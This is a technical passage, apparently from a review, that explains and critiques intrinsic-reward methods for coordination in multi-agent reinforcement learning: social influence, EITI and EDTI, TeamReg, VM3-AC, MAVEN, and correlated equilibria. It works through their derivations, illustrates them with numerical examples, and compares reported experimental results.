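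Jaques and colleagues also sampled 100 combinations of settings and seeds and compared how much agents were influenced with how much reward they received. The correlation was .67 in Cleanup and .34 in Harvest, which they took as evidence that the messages contained useful information. The correlation could also arise because some settings train better agents, raising both influence and reward. The argument that listeners ignore useless messages applies only to messages. An agent can influence a teammate physically without helping it, for instance by standing in its way, and Jaques and colleagues accept that influence may be uncooperative in some tasks.

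### Attempts to reproduce the result

Heemskerk's 2020 master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, compared several types of agent in Cleanup and Harvest with and without intrinsic rewards, including a new combination of curiosity and social empowerment. The thesis reports no conclusive evidence that intrinsic rewards changed the results. Heemskerk trained the agents with PPO instead of A3C and did not tune their settings, and the agents failed in Harvest altogether.

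Eugene Vinitsky and Natasha Jaques started the public code for the two games, and Heemskerk later extended it. The documentation in timf34's copy of *Sequential Social Dilemma Games* shows results only for untuned PPO and describes A3C as untested. These runs neither confirm nor refute the original result, which depended on A3C and an extensive search over settings, but they do suggest that adding the reward to another learner does not automatically produce the gain.

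### Influence on what happens to others

An agent can sometimes help a teammate without changing the teammate's decision. If a door opens only while someone stands on a switch, an agent on the switch helps a teammate get through even if the teammate would have tried the door anyway. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, therefore reward an agent for changing another agent's *transitions*, meaning the states the other agent reaches next. They propose two versions of this reward and combine both with a curiosity bonus for reaching rarely visited states.

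Exploration via information-theoretic influence (EITI) uses the mutual information between agent 2's next state and agent 1's state and action, given agent 2's own state and action. The resulting bonus for agent 1 is

log [ p(s₂′|s₁,s₂,a₁,a₂) / p(s₂′|s₂,a₂) ].

The numerator is the probability of what happened to agent 2, given what both agents did. The denominator is the probability of the same outcome given only what agent 2 did, averaged over what agent 1 usually does.

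In Wang and colleagues' push-box task, a box moves only if two agents push it in the same direction at the same time. Suppose agent 1 joins in on a quarter of the occasions when agent 2 pushes. Given only agent 2's action, the probability that the box moves is then 0.25. When agent 1 joins and the box moves, agent 1 earns log₂(1/0.25) = 2 bits. When agent 1 does not join, it earns log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.4 bits.

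This bonus can be positive even when the agents' actions are independent. Agent 1 could join at random, ignoring agent 2's actions, and still receive it. Ordinary decentralised agents can therefore receive the bonus without taking turns or sharing a signal. EITI rewards joint actions that have a joint effect, and the actions can become dependent as the agents learn to repeat them.

Exploration via decision-theoretic influence (EDTI) adds the value of the effect. Its bonus for agent 1 is

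u₂ + γ ( 1 − p(s₂′|s₂,a₂) / p(s₂′|s₁,s₂,a₁,a₂) ) V₂(s′),

where u₂ is agent 2's curiosity bonus and V₂(s′) is the future reward, curiosity included, that agent 2 can expect from the new situation. In the push-box example the bracket is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 when agent 1 joins and 0.25 when it does not. If the new position is worthless to agent 2, this part of the bonus is zero however strong the influence. EDTI thereby discourages influence for its own sake, but it depends on a value estimate that is poor early in training.

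Wang and colleagues tested both versions in grid worlds with sparse rewards, using PPO and five seeds. In a task with one door and two switches, one agent must hold the door open for its partner, which must then step on the second switch to let the first agent in. The EITI bonus highlighted the switches and the door within 100 updates, while the EDTI bonus took about 2,100. Agents trained with either bonus learned the task much faster than a single controller running both agents. Agents trained with social influence plus a curiosity bonus did not learn it within the experiment's 9,000 updates.

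A second task had four rooms, only one of which contained a reward. After 7,400 updates, EITI still treated all three doors alike, while EDTI singled out the useful one and performed better. In push-box, the baselines, including social influence, struggled to earn any reward.

The results also support comparing agent 2's expected reward against an average over what agent 1 might have done. Adding the expected reward directly to agent 1's bonus confused the agents, because it also changes with agent 2's own exploration. However, the comparison requires the algorithm to estimate transition probabilities. A table of counts for the one-door task took 1.6 gigabytes per agent. Replacing the table with a small neural network made learning somewhat slower.

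In *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents*, Fayad and Ibrahim (2021) reran all three methods as baselines for their own method, with ten runs each. The table gives averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Method | Push-box, team reward | Four rooms, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| EDTI | 136 (45) | 0.34 (0.02) |
| Social influence | 87 (66) | 0.25 (0.10) |
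| EITI | 75 (79) | 0.46 (0.06) |
| Fayad and Ibrahim's method | 147 (34) | 0.68 (0.04) |

Here EITI beat EDTI in the four-room task, the reverse of what Wang and colleagues found. Social influence did no worse than EITI in push-box, where the spreads are almost as large as the averages. Success in push-box earns a reward of 1,000, so no method came close to solving it reliably. Both comparisons come from researchers with a competing method, and they rank the influence rewards differently. Social influence finished last or near the bottom in both, which makes it a weak choice for team tasks where the difficulty is finding a joint action.

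### Influence rewards in 2025 and 2026

Most recent work still rewards influence but is more selective about which influence it rewards. *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) combines influence on peers with curiosity, as Wang and colleagues had done. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concentrates all the agents' influence on a few key parts of the state, so that their effects add up. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the extra reward to a single agent. It analyses which agents' decisions depend on which others, then rewards the chosen agent for its causal effect on an outcome that the designer wants. *MAGIC* (2026) makes the reward for causal influence conditional on an estimate of advantage.

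*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) introduces LEICA, a method that rewards agents for influencing their opponents. LEICA separates the parts of the state that the team's actions change directly, such as its own positions, from the parts that opponents mainly control. A learned model predicts how the opponents' part will develop, and LEICA measures how sensitive that prediction is to each of the team's own variables. It weights each sensitivity by how much the variable matters to the team's expected reward, then rewards agents for changes in the variables with high weighted scores.

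Two standard methods, MAPPO and QMIX, won about 60% of simulated battles against the opponent strategies they had trained on and about 20% against new ones, which motivated LEICA. It improved on existing methods against both. The opponents react to the team but do not learn, so the model of their responses stays valid.

Language-model agents also need a precise target. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained agents for games in which players hide their roles and vote on whom to trust. Rewarding only wins gave unstable results. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 and ended at about 0.38. Agents learned to steer other players' votes and team approvals when the reward specified the intended change in those decisions. These gains depended more on how the researchers defined the reward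 than gains in inferring hidden roles did. Jaques and colleagues' original formula rewards any change in another agent's behaviour, so it leaves the choice of which changes to encourage to the task reward.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) has agents maximise control over their own future states, and rejects influence over others as the objective. The agents treat one another as structured interference. A designer can still produce helpful behaviour by having one agent maximise another's control instead of its own.

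In *Topology Enhanced MARL for Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision-Making of CAVs*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split the reward for connected vehicles into two terms, following the mutual information formula. One term encourages higher entropy in the traffic patterns that the vehicles reach, and the other encourages lower conditional entropy so that the vehicles settle into cooperative combinations. The second term rewards predictability whether or not one vehicle caused the other's behaviour.

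## The case for rewarding predictable simultaneous actions

The influence rewards of Jaques and colleagues either make agents act in turn or reward an effect that arrives one step later. Some joint actions, however, must be simultaneous. Kim and colleagues give the example of a wolf pack, which hunts better when the wolves move at the same moment than when each reacts to what another did a step earlier. The methods TeamReg and VM3-AC therefore encourage agents to choose actions that their teammates could have predicted at the same time step.

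### TeamReg: acting as teammates expect

Roy and colleagues start from the idea that an agent must be able to predict its teammates to coordinate with them. They hypothesise that, conversely, training agents to be predictable will make them coordinate. Their method, team regularisation (TeamReg), builds on MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), in which each agent has a deterministic policy and a centralised critic.

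TeamReg adds extra outputs, called prediction heads, to each agent's policy network. Agent i has one head for each teammate. The head for agent j takes agent i's own observation oᵢ and outputs a guess, μ̂ᵢⱼ(oᵢ), at the action μⱼ(oⱼ) that agent j is choosing at that moment. For continuous actions, such as a force in some direction, the score for the guess is the negative mean squared error:

Tᵢⱼ = −E[ ( μⱼ(oⱼ) − μ̂ᵢⱼ(oᵢ) )² ].

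For discrete actions it is the negative KL divergence between the teammate's real action probabilities and the predicted ones:

Tᵢⱼ = −E[ D( πⱼ(·|oⱼ) ‖ π̂ᵢⱼ(·|oᵢ) ) ].

Both scores are zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. Agent i maximises

Jᵢ = (expected return) + λ₁ Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ + λ₂ Σⱼ Tⱼᵢ,

where the sums run over its teammates. The weight λ₁ improves agent i's predictions of the others. The weight λ₂ changes agent i's own actions so that they fall closer to what its teammates predict. Suppose agent 1 predicts that agent 2 will move 0.2 to the right, and agent 2 actually moves 0.8. Then λ₁ pulls agent 1's prediction up towards 0.8, and λ₂ pulls agent 2's action down towards 0.2. With λ₂ at zero, TeamReg is ordinary teammate modelling, because no agent has any reason to be predictable.

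The heads are cheap. With three agents they add about 1.25% to the number of parameters, and the agents don't need them after training.

λ₂ also discourages agents from responding to information that only they can observe. Under squared error, agent i's best prediction is the average action that agent j's policy takes given what agent i observes. The remaining error is the variance of agent j's action around that average, which comes entirely from information that agent j has and agent i lacks. Suppose agent 2 sees a target that is equally likely to be on its left or its right, and agent 1 cannot see it. Agent 2 moves a distance c towards the target, with c between 0 and 1, and earns a return of c. Agent 1's best prediction is 0, so the squared error is c², and agent 2 maximises c − λ₂c². At λ₂ = 1, the top of the range that Roy and colleagues searched, the best choice is c = 0.5, half the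 distance that would maximise the return. At λ₂ = 0.5 or below, agent 2 still moves the full distance.

TeamReg's objective contains no entropy term, so two agents that always do the same thing whatever they observe receive the highest possible predictability score, which is zero. The algorithm explores by adding separate random noise to each agent's action, so in a given state the agents' actions are independent and their mutual information is zero. TeamReg does, however, make each agent's policy easier for its teammates to predict. Roy and colleagues suggest that this may still improve exploration when the task gives no reward yet, since predictable agents may search in a more structured way. That is plausible, because the noise varies each agent's action around its policy, and predictable policies would shift the area that the team searches.

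The predictability scores are also used only in the policy update. The critic learns from the task reward alone, so training encourages an agent to act predictably now, but not to move towards situations where it will be more predictable later.

Roy and colleagues acknowledge that agents can coordinate unproductively. In *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) looks back on TeamReg and describes a task with a competitive element in which the predictable agent became "subservient to its teammate" and stopped pursuing its own goals.

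### A shared signal and a learned predictor

VM3-AC (variational maximum mutual information multi-agent actor-critic) rewards variety as well as predictability. It adds the mutual information between agents' actions to the team reward. This bonus is always zero when agents choose their actions independently, so Kim and colleagues give every policy a shared signal z. At each time step, the algorithm draws a new z from a standard Gaussian distribution and passes the same value to all agents. In the continuous-control experiments, z has eight or ten dimensions.

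Each agent then draws its action from πᵢ(·|s,z), and the probability of a joint action in state s becomes

P(a₁,…,a_N|s) = E_z[ π₁(a₁|s,z) × … × π_N(a_N|s,z) ].

The agents choose independently for any fixed value of z, but their choices can depend on one another when averaged over z. For example, if both wheels of the vehicle go left when z is positive and right when it is negative, their actions always match, although neither observes the other.

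The next problem is to calculate the mutual information. Written with the conditional entropy, it is

I(aᵢ;aⱼ|s) = H(aⱼ|s) + E[ log p(aⱼ|aᵢ,s) ],

where p(aⱼ|aᵢ,s) is the true probability of agent j's action for an observer who has seen agent i's. To compute p exactly, the algorithm would have to average over every value of z that could have produced aᵢ.

Kim and colleagues instead train a network, q(aⱼ|aᵢ,s), to approximate p. For any q,

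E[ log p(aⱼ|aᵢ,s) ] = E[ log q(aⱼ|aᵢ,s) ] + E[ D(p‖q) ].

The KL divergence is never negative, so dropping it can only make the right-hand side smaller. This gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

I(aᵢ;aⱼ|s) ≥ H(aⱼ|s) + E[ log q(aⱼ|aᵢ,s) ].

The gap between the mutual information and the bound is exactly the predictor's error. For example, if two agents each choose left or right with equal probability and match nine times in ten, the mutual information between their actions is 0.53 bits. If q gives a match a probability of 0.7, E[log₂ q] is 0.9 log₂ 0.7 + 0.1 log₂ 0.3 = −0.64, and the bound is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 bits. If q has learned nothing and gives a match a probability of 0.5, the bound is 0. If q is badly wrong and gives a match a probability of 0.1, the bound is −2 bits, so a poor predictor can turn the bonus into a penalty even for agents whose actions depend on one another.

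Training raises the bound in two ways at once. It makes the predictor more accurate, which closes the gap between the bound and the true value, and it changes the policies so that an observer can infer more about one action from the other.

Mutual information is symmetric, so the bound also holds with i and j exchanged. Averaging the two versions gives

I(aᵢ;aⱼ|s) ≥ ½ { H(aᵢ|s) + H(aⱼ|s) + E[ log q(aⱼ|aᵢ,s) + log q(aᵢ|aⱼ,s) ] }.

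### What each agent maximises

Kim and colleagues put the symmetric bound into the objective in place of the mutual information, add it up over all pairs, and collect the parts that depend on each agent. Agent i then maximises

Jᵢ = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( rₜ + β H(aᵢ|sₜ) + (β/N) Σⱼ ( log q(aᵢ|aⱼ,sₜ) + log q(aⱼ|aᵢ,sₜ) ) ) ],

where N is the number of agents, the inner sum runs over agent i's teammates, and β = αN. The predictability term therefore works in both directions. The part with log q(aᵢ|aⱼ,s) is higher when teammates' actions predict agent i's action, and the part with log q(aⱼ|aᵢ,s) is higher when agent i's action predicts theirs.

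For continuous actions, q is a Gaussian with fixed variance σ², centred on the network's guess. Then log q is a constant minus (aⱼ − guess)²/(2σ²), so the predictability term is a squared error, as in TeamReg. The table compares the two methods with the plain entropy bonus.

| Part of agent i's objective | Independent entropy bonus | VM3-AC | TeamReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | Yes | Yes | Yes |
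| Entropy of its own action | Weight α | Weight β | None |
| How well teammates could predict its action | None | Weight β/N for each teammate, using the teammate's action | Weight λ₂, using the teammate's observation |
| How well it could predict teammates' actions | None | Weight β/N for each teammate, using its own action | Weight λ₁, using its own observation |
| Randomness | Private | Private and shared | Private |
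| Critic includes the bonus | Yes | Yes | No |

In their 2020 preprint, Kim and colleagues point out that VM3-AC without the predictability term is a soft actor-critic with a centralised critic for each agent. Using only the entropy bonus is thus a special case of VM3-AC, so any difference between the two methods must come from the predictability term and the signal that makes it possible.

When the predictor is perfect and β is 1, the bonus for two agents whose actions have equal entropy is the mutual information between those actions. Agents that choose their actions by a shared coin flip get the same entropy score as agents that flip separate coins, and the same predictability score as agents that never vary their actions. Adding the two terms gives the agents with the shared coin a higher bonus than either of the others.

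The predictability term also reduces the reward an agent gets for varying its actions independently of its teammates. If its choices are unrelated to theirs, each extra bit of entropy adds β to its reward but also makes its action one bit harder to predict from each of its N − 1 teammates' actions, which subtracts β(N − 1)/N. The net gain is β/N, which is half of the entropy bonus in a team of two and a tenth in a team of ten. An agent gets the full β only for variation that can be predicted from each teammate's action.

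The remaining β/N arises because Kim and colleagues weight each agent's entropy by αN, whereas summing the symmetric bound over all pairs gives α(N − 1). The difference is an ordinary entropy bonus of weight α on top of the mutual information. It makes the objective slightly different from the one they set out to maximise, but it's probably useful. The mutual information between two agents is zero if either never varies its actions, so when both are fixed, neither can raise it alone. The extra bonus rewards at least one of them for starting to vary.

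The objective also measures dependence only between pairs of agents. Suppose three agents each go left or right, and together they choose uniformly at random among the four combinations with an even number of lefts. Any two agents' choices are independent, but together they determine the third's. The mutual information is zero for every pair, so the exact bonus is zero, even though some tasks might require this kind of dependence.

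### The backup and its two guarantees

VM3-AC learns values as soft actor-critic does, with the predictability term added. Each agent has its own estimate Qᵢ(s,a) of what the team can expect after a joint action a in state s, including agent i's bonuses. The update is

Qᵢ(s,a) ← r(s,a) + γ E[ Vᵢ(s′) ],

where s′ is the next state and the value of a state is

Vᵢ(s) = E[ Qᵢ(s,a) − β log π̃ᵢ(aᵢ|s) + (β/N) Σⱼ ( log q(aᵢ|aⱼ,s) + log q(aⱼ|aᵢ,s) ) ].

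The expectation averages over z and the actions the agents choose for each z. Here π̃ᵢ(aᵢ|s) = E_z[πᵢ(aᵢ|s,z)] is agent i's policy as seen by an observer who cannot see the signal z. The average of −log π̃ᵢ is the entropy H(aᵢ|s) from the objective.

Because the bonus is part of the value of the next state, agents learn to seek states where they can vary their actions together. Suppose β is 0.1 and two states offer the same task reward, but in the first the two agents choose their actions using one shared fair coin flip, while in the second each flips its own coin. The first state is worth 0.1 × ln 2 ≈ 0.07 more. TeamReg lacks this incentive because its critic does not include the predictability scores.

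Kim and colleagues prove two propositions about the method. The first is that if the policies and the predictor stay fixed, repeating the evaluation update from any starting estimate converges to the correct Qᵢ. The proof treats the bonus as part of the reward, so each round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ, and the error shrinks toward zero. The proof covers finite sets of states and actions, and extends to infinite sets if the values stay bounded.

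The second proposition concerns improvement. If agent i chooses the policy and predictor that maximise the expression inside Vᵢ(s), using the old Qᵢ, while its teammates keep their old policies, then the new Qᵢ is at least as high as the old one for every state and joint action. The old policy and predictor were among the options, so the new choice cannot do worse for one step. Applying the same inequality at each later step extends the result to the whole future.

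Both propositions assume that every agent observes the full state and that the maximisation is exact. The second also holds only when one agent changes at a time, whereas the algorithm adjusts all the agents in each round of training. Improvements that work separately can cancel out when made together, as when both wheels switch direction at once. Liu and colleagues avoid this in HASAC by updating the agents in sequence, but VM3-AC has no comparable guarantee.

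Even updating agents in sequence would not be enough to extend HASAC's guarantee to VM3-AC, because VM3-AC's agents do not share one objective. Each agent's objective counts its own entropy but not its teammates'. Suppose both wheels always go left, and the first starts choosing by coin flip. If the task reward stays the same, the first wheel's objective rises by half of β for each bit of entropy. The second wheel's objective falls by the same amount, since its action no longer predicts the first wheel's. An update that improves one agent's objective can therefore lower another's, even when they earn the same reward.

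### The training loop

The practical algorithm gives each agent a policy that takes its own observation and z, a predictor, and networks that estimate Vᵢ and Qᵢ. The value networks receive the full state or all the agents' observations. One predictor network serves all of an agent's teammates, with an extra input that identifies which teammate it should predict. Since the state may be only partly visible, the predictor uses the two agents' observations in its place. Training repeats these steps:

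1. Draw one z for the current time step. Every agent chooses an action from its own observation and z, and the algorithm stores the observations, actions and reward. It does not store z.
2. Take a batch of stored steps and draw a new z for each.
3. Let the current policies choose new actions for those observations, with all agents using the same new z. Use these actions to update the estimate of Vᵢ.
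4. Update Qᵢ towards the stored reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Each agent has two Qᵢ networks, and the algorithm uses the lower estimate when it updates Vᵢ, because single estimates tend to be too high.
5. Adjust each policy and its predictor to increase Qᵢ plus the entropy and predictability terms.
6. Move a slowly changing copy of the Vᵢ network, which supplies the targets in step 4, a little towards the current one.

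For StarCraft battles, where actions are discrete, Kim and colleagues apply the same idea to FOP, the entropy-based method that HASAC outperformed. They let z take one of three values and replace FOP's entropy term with the mutual information bound.

Two shortcuts in the loop affect what the agents learn. The first is that the algorithm uses the policy's probability for the z it has just drawn, so −log πᵢ(aᵢ|oᵢ,z) replaces −log π̃ᵢ(aᵢ|oᵢ). Computing π̃ᵢ itself would require averaging over many values of z. In the 2020 preprint, Kim and colleagues also estimate this average from a single sample.

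The second shortcut is that the policies learn directly from only half of the predictability term. Early in training the predictor is inaccurate, and Kim and colleagues found log q(aᵢ|aⱼ) more sensitive to its errors. They therefore pass gradients, which determine how a network's weights change, only through log q(aⱼ|aᵢ). An agent's policy thus learns to choose actions that help predict its teammates' actions. How well the teammates' actions predict its own still counts in the value estimates but has no direct effect on its policy.

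### What the bonus rewards in the climbing game

In the climbing game, (A,A) earns 11, (B,B) earns 7 and (C,C) earns 5, while (A,B) and (B,A) each lose 30. Under the exact objective, a pair of agents that always plays (A,A), the best joint action, receives no bonus, because the bonus rewards them for continuing to vary their actions together.

Suppose the agents use z to choose between the three matching pairs and never mismatch. With an accurate predictor, the predictability term is zero, and each agent's objective is the average payoff plus β times the entropy of the choice between pairs. The best probabilities are then

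P(pair) ∝ exp( payoff/β ).

A single agent with three options and an entropy bonus would follow the same rule. The shared signal reduces a game with nine joint actions to a choice among three. The table shows the resulting behaviour.

| β | Share of (A,A) | Share of (B,B) | Share of (C,C) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 2% | 0.2% | 10.9 |
| 5 | 57% | 26% | 17% | 8.9 |

At β = 5 the agents give up about 2 points of payoff per round to earn a bonus of about 4.9, and this loss continues if β never falls. Two independent agents who chose A, B and C in the same proportions would have the same individual entropies, but their average payoff would be −4.3. The shared signal therefore lets the agents vary their actions with a much smaller loss, though it doesn't eliminate the loss. In their StarCraft experiments, Kim and colleagues lower the temperature from 0.5 to 0.05 over the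 first 200,000 steps, which reduces the loss as training goes on.

The bonus can also favour pairs of agents that earn less reward. At β = 10, a pair that alternates evenly between (B,B) and (C,C) earns 6 on average and a bonus of 10 × ln 2 ≈ 6.9. Its total of 12.9 beats the 11 from always playing (A,A). Li, Tang and colleagues (2022) report in *PMIC* that strong correlation also occurs when agents cooperate poorly, and that simply maximising mutual information can hinder learning.

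A good optimum also doesn't help if the agents can't reach it. Suppose both agents have settled on (B,B) and ignore z. The second proposition lets one agent improve while the other stays at B. Since the partner never varies, the first agent keeps only half of its entropy bonus, and its best policy weights each action by exp(2 × payoff/β). At β = 5, it would try A about once in three million steps, compared with about once in 2,000 under a plain entropy bonus of the same weight. The predictability term therefore makes trials by one agent alone much rarer, and it can make joint trials more common only once both agents respond to z. In games where both agents have to switch together, VM3-AC depends heavily on whether they learn to use z.

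### What the implementation rewards

Replacing π̃ᵢ(aᵢ|oᵢ) with πᵢ(aᵢ|oᵢ,z) changes the entropy bonus. The exact objective uses H(aᵢ|s), which counts all the variation in an agent's actions, while the implementation uses H(aᵢ|s,z), which counts only the variation that remains once z is known. The implementation therefore gives no entropy bonus for variation that comes from the shared signal, which is the variation that can correlate the agents' actions.

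A small example shows how much this matters. Let two agents in a fixed state choose

aᵢ = wz + nᵢ,

where z is a single standard Gaussian number, w is the weight that both agents give it, and nᵢ is private Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The entropy of a Gaussian variable rises with half the natural logarithm of its variance. With w = 1, each action has a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Knowing the other agent's action reduces this to 0.45, and knowing z reduces it to 0.25. In nats, which are units of about 1.44 bits, the bonus per unit of β is

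- exact: ½ ln(1.25/0.45) = 0.51, which is the mutual information
- as implemented: ½ ln(0.25/0.45) = −0.29

If the agents ignore the shared signal z, both quantities are zero. The implemented bonus is therefore lower for agents that use the signal than for agents that ignore it, and the gap widens as they rely on it more.

| Weight w on the shared signal | Mutual information | Bonus as implemented |
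|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 0.51 | −0.29 |
| 2 | 1.08 | −0.33 |

Once z is known, the agents choose independently, so one agent's action can help an observer predict the other's only through what it reveals about z. An observer who knows z can therefore predict the second action at least as well as one who knows only the first, which means H(aⱼ|s,z) ≤ H(aⱼ|aᵢ,s). The implemented bonus for a pair of similar agents is the left side minus the right side, so it is never above zero. Since mutual information is never below zero, the bonus is still a valid lower bound on it, but one that every pair of agents satisfies.

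The error is also largest where the method should work best, because for each agent it equals the mutual information between the agent's action and the signal z. In the example with w = 1, the error is 0.80 nats. It is zero only if the agent ignores z.

If the bonus does not favour using the signal z, the task reward has to, and it does so only weakly. Suppose the agents get more reward when their actions match. The reward then pushes their two weights on z towards each other, but two weights of zero match as well as two weights of one. As Amato notes, a team with a shared reward always has a deterministic best joint policy, so the agents don't need z once they know the task.

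Kim and colleagues do give an example in which agents learn to use the signal z without a mutual information bonus. Two agents start two units apart and have to meet while moving upwards. Training adjusts only the weights on z, using a reward based on the distance between the agents. One agent learns positive weights for horizontal movement and the other learns negative weights, so they move towards each other. In this example, however, each component of z is always between 0 and 0.1, so a weight on it always pushes the agent in the same direction, which is all the task needs. VM3-AC draws z from a distribution with a mean of zero, so the same weights would push an agent one way as often as the other.

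Training the policies only on log q(aⱼ|aᵢ) restores some of the missing incentive. In the example with w = 1 for both agents, a small increase in the first agent's weight on z raises its bonus at a rate of 0.76β per unit of weight under the exact objective. With the implemented entropy and the full predictability term, the bonus falls at a rate of 0.04β. But the log q(aⱼ|aᵢ) part rises at a rate of 0.18β, because a larger weight makes the first agent's action a clearer sign of z and so makes its teammate easier to predict. The policy update therefore still favours the signal, at about a quarter of the strength that the exact objective would provide.

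This remaining push is zero if the second agent ignores z, because the first agent's action then gives no information about the second's. The exact objective would still encourage the first agent to respond to z, at a rate of 0.4β, because the extra variation would raise its entropy. In the implementation, either the task reward or nonzero initial weights must start both agents responding to z.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that moving the average over z outside the logarithm introduces an error, but say the approximation works well. They give no measurement of the mutual information alongside that statement. High returns alone would not establish that the agents were earning the bonus described in the derivation, because the agents could also benefit from their private entropy, the extra signal as an input, or the one-sided gradient.

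## The case for a shared signal that selects a team plan

VM3-AC draws a new shared signal z at every time step and rewards agents for varying their actions together. A simpler use of a shared signal is to choose a plan for the whole team. If all the agents read the same signal and have learned which part of the plan it assigns to them, their actions depend on one another without any reward for dependence.

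How long the agents keep the signal matters. Suppose the goal of Roy and colleagues' two-wheel vehicle lies ten positions to the right. If separate coin flips set each wheel's direction at every step, the vehicle drives straight there about once in a million attempts. If one shared flip sets both directions at each step, it does so once in 1,024 attempts. If one shared flip sets the direction for the whole episode, it does so in half of all attempts. Mahajan and colleagues built MAVEN (multi-agent variational exploration) around keeping one shared signal for a whole episode.

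### Why QMIX explores poorly

MAVEN extends QMIX, which in 2019 was the leading method on the StarCraft benchmark. In QMIX, each agent has a network that scores its own actions, and a mixing network combines the chosen scores into an estimate of the team's future reward. The mixing network has only non-negative weights, so a higher individual score never lowers the team estimate. Each agent can therefore pick its own top-scoring action, and together these actions maximize the team estimate.

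However, QMIX cannot represent a task in which the ranking of an agent's actions depends on what its partner does. Mahajan and colleagues illustrate this with a game for two agents:

| | Second agent plays A | Second agent plays B | Second agent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent plays A | 10.4 | 0 | 10 |
| First agent plays B | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| First agent plays C | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Action A is the best reply to A and the worst reply to B. After training on all nine joint actions equally often, QMIX valued (C,C) at 11.87 and (A,A) at 6.08. Its agents therefore choose (C,C), which earns 10, over (A,A), which earns 10.4. The payoff estimates are wrong here, whereas in the climbing game the agents would go wrong even if the critic had every payoff right, because they average over their partner's behaviour.

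The loss is small in this example, but Mahajan and colleagues prove a theorem that allows for much larger ones. With two agents and three actions, its bound means that QMIX still chooses the safe reward of 10 when (A,A) gives a reward as high as 15. More random exploration does not help, because a second theorem gives a minimum probability of failure for ε-greedy agents that rises with the exploration rate. Mahajan and colleagues explain that the non-negative weights can stop the network from retaining the true value of an action that it currently estimates to be low.

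### One plan per episode

MAVEN keeps the mixing network but makes the agents' scores depend on z, so each value of z gives a different estimate of the team's reward. Every estimate still has QMIX's limitation, but they can err in different places, and one of them may favour the right joint action. Training works as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, a small network takes the initial state and a random number and outputs z.
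2. All the agents choose their top-scoring actions for that z, and they keep the same z until the episode ends.
3. The algorithm updates the agents' scores and the mixing network by Q-learning, using the z from that episode.
4. It adjusts the network that chooses z towards values that led to a higher total reward.

These steps alone would allow every value of z to produce the same behaviour. MAVEN therefore adds the mutual information between z and the trajectory τ, which is the sequence of states and joint actions in the episode:

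I(z;τ) = H(z) − H(z|τ) ≥ H(z) + E[ log q(z|τ) ].

Here q is a learned network that guesses z from the trajectory, and the bound works the same way as VM3-AC's. With 16 equally likely values of z, the bonus is 4 bits if q always identifies the right value, and zero if all the values lead to the same behaviour.

The network that chooses the shared signal z learns only from the task reward, so the team can settle on one plan once that plan proves best, but VM3-AC's bonus discourages this.

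Mahajan and colleagues demonstrated the method in a ten-step matrix game. The payoffs in its first state have the same structure as the table above, and a joint action that earns nothing ends the game. The best policy starts with one particular joint action, finishes with a different one, and earns 13 in total. Over 20 random initialisations, the median QMIX run got stuck at 10 and the median MAVEN run reached 13.

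In StarCraft, MAVEN clearly beat QMIX and three other methods on two of the hardest maps and performed about as well as QMIX on easier ones. The most direct evidence for committed plans came from a map with two corridors leading to the enemy. When Mahajan and colleagues closed the shorter corridor after 5 million training steps, MAVEN soon switched to the longer one, but QMIX did not recover. On a corridor map with 16 values of z, choosing z uniformly at random gave worse results than learning to choose it, and also removing the information bonus made the results worse still.

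These results are now mainly of historical interest. In a later comparison by Liu and colleagues, MAPPO, which has no shared signal, won most of its games on the two hardest maps, "corridor" and "6h vs 8z".

Some later methods explore without a single plan for the whole team. In *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration*, Kontogiannis, Papathanasiou and colleagues (2025) reward each agent for finding new observations that also help its teammates infer the parts of the state they cannot see. Goel, Omama and colleagues (2025) credit MAVEN as the first method to encourage diverse exploration through a latent variable, but their own method, *R3DM*, gives each agent its own role, inferred from that agent's history.

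The R3DM paper gives the example of two drones facing two fires. If the drones start with similar observations, methods that infer roles only from past behaviour tend to give them the same role and send both to the same fire. R3DM adds a reward for roles that lead to different future behaviour. In StarCraft, R3DM raised win rates by up to 20% over earlier role-based methods.

### Correlated equilibrium and the traffic light

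The idea of acting on a common random signal comes from game theory, where Robert Aumann proposed the *correlated equilibrium* in 1974. When two cars meet at a junction, each can go or stop, and the best outcomes are those in which exactly one goes. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Signal Instructed Coordination in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that drivers who decide independently cannot produce both of these outcomes half the time each. A traffic light can do so by showing one driver green and the other red. Neither driver gains by disobeying it, because a driver who sees red expects the other car to go and would crash by going too, while a driver who sees green expects the other to stop and would waste time by stopping.

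More formally, a mediator draws a joint action a from a distribution σ and tells each player only its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if

Σ σ(a) [ uᵢ(aᵢ,a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(φ(aᵢ),a₋ᵢ) ] ≥ 0

for every player i and every rule φ that replaces recommended actions with others, where uᵢ is the player's payoff and the sum runs over joint actions. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, the players randomise independently.

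*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) shows the benefit of a shared signal in a game of chicken with the textbook payoffs. Two drivers who both give way get 6 each. If only one gives way, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If they crash, both get 0. Half the time, a mediator tells both drivers to give way. Otherwise, it tells one to go and the other to give way, with each driver equally likely to be told to go. A driver told to give way averages 4.67 whether they obey or go, so disobeying brings no gain. The drivers' combined payoff averages 10.5, compared with at most 9.33 in a Nash equilibrium.

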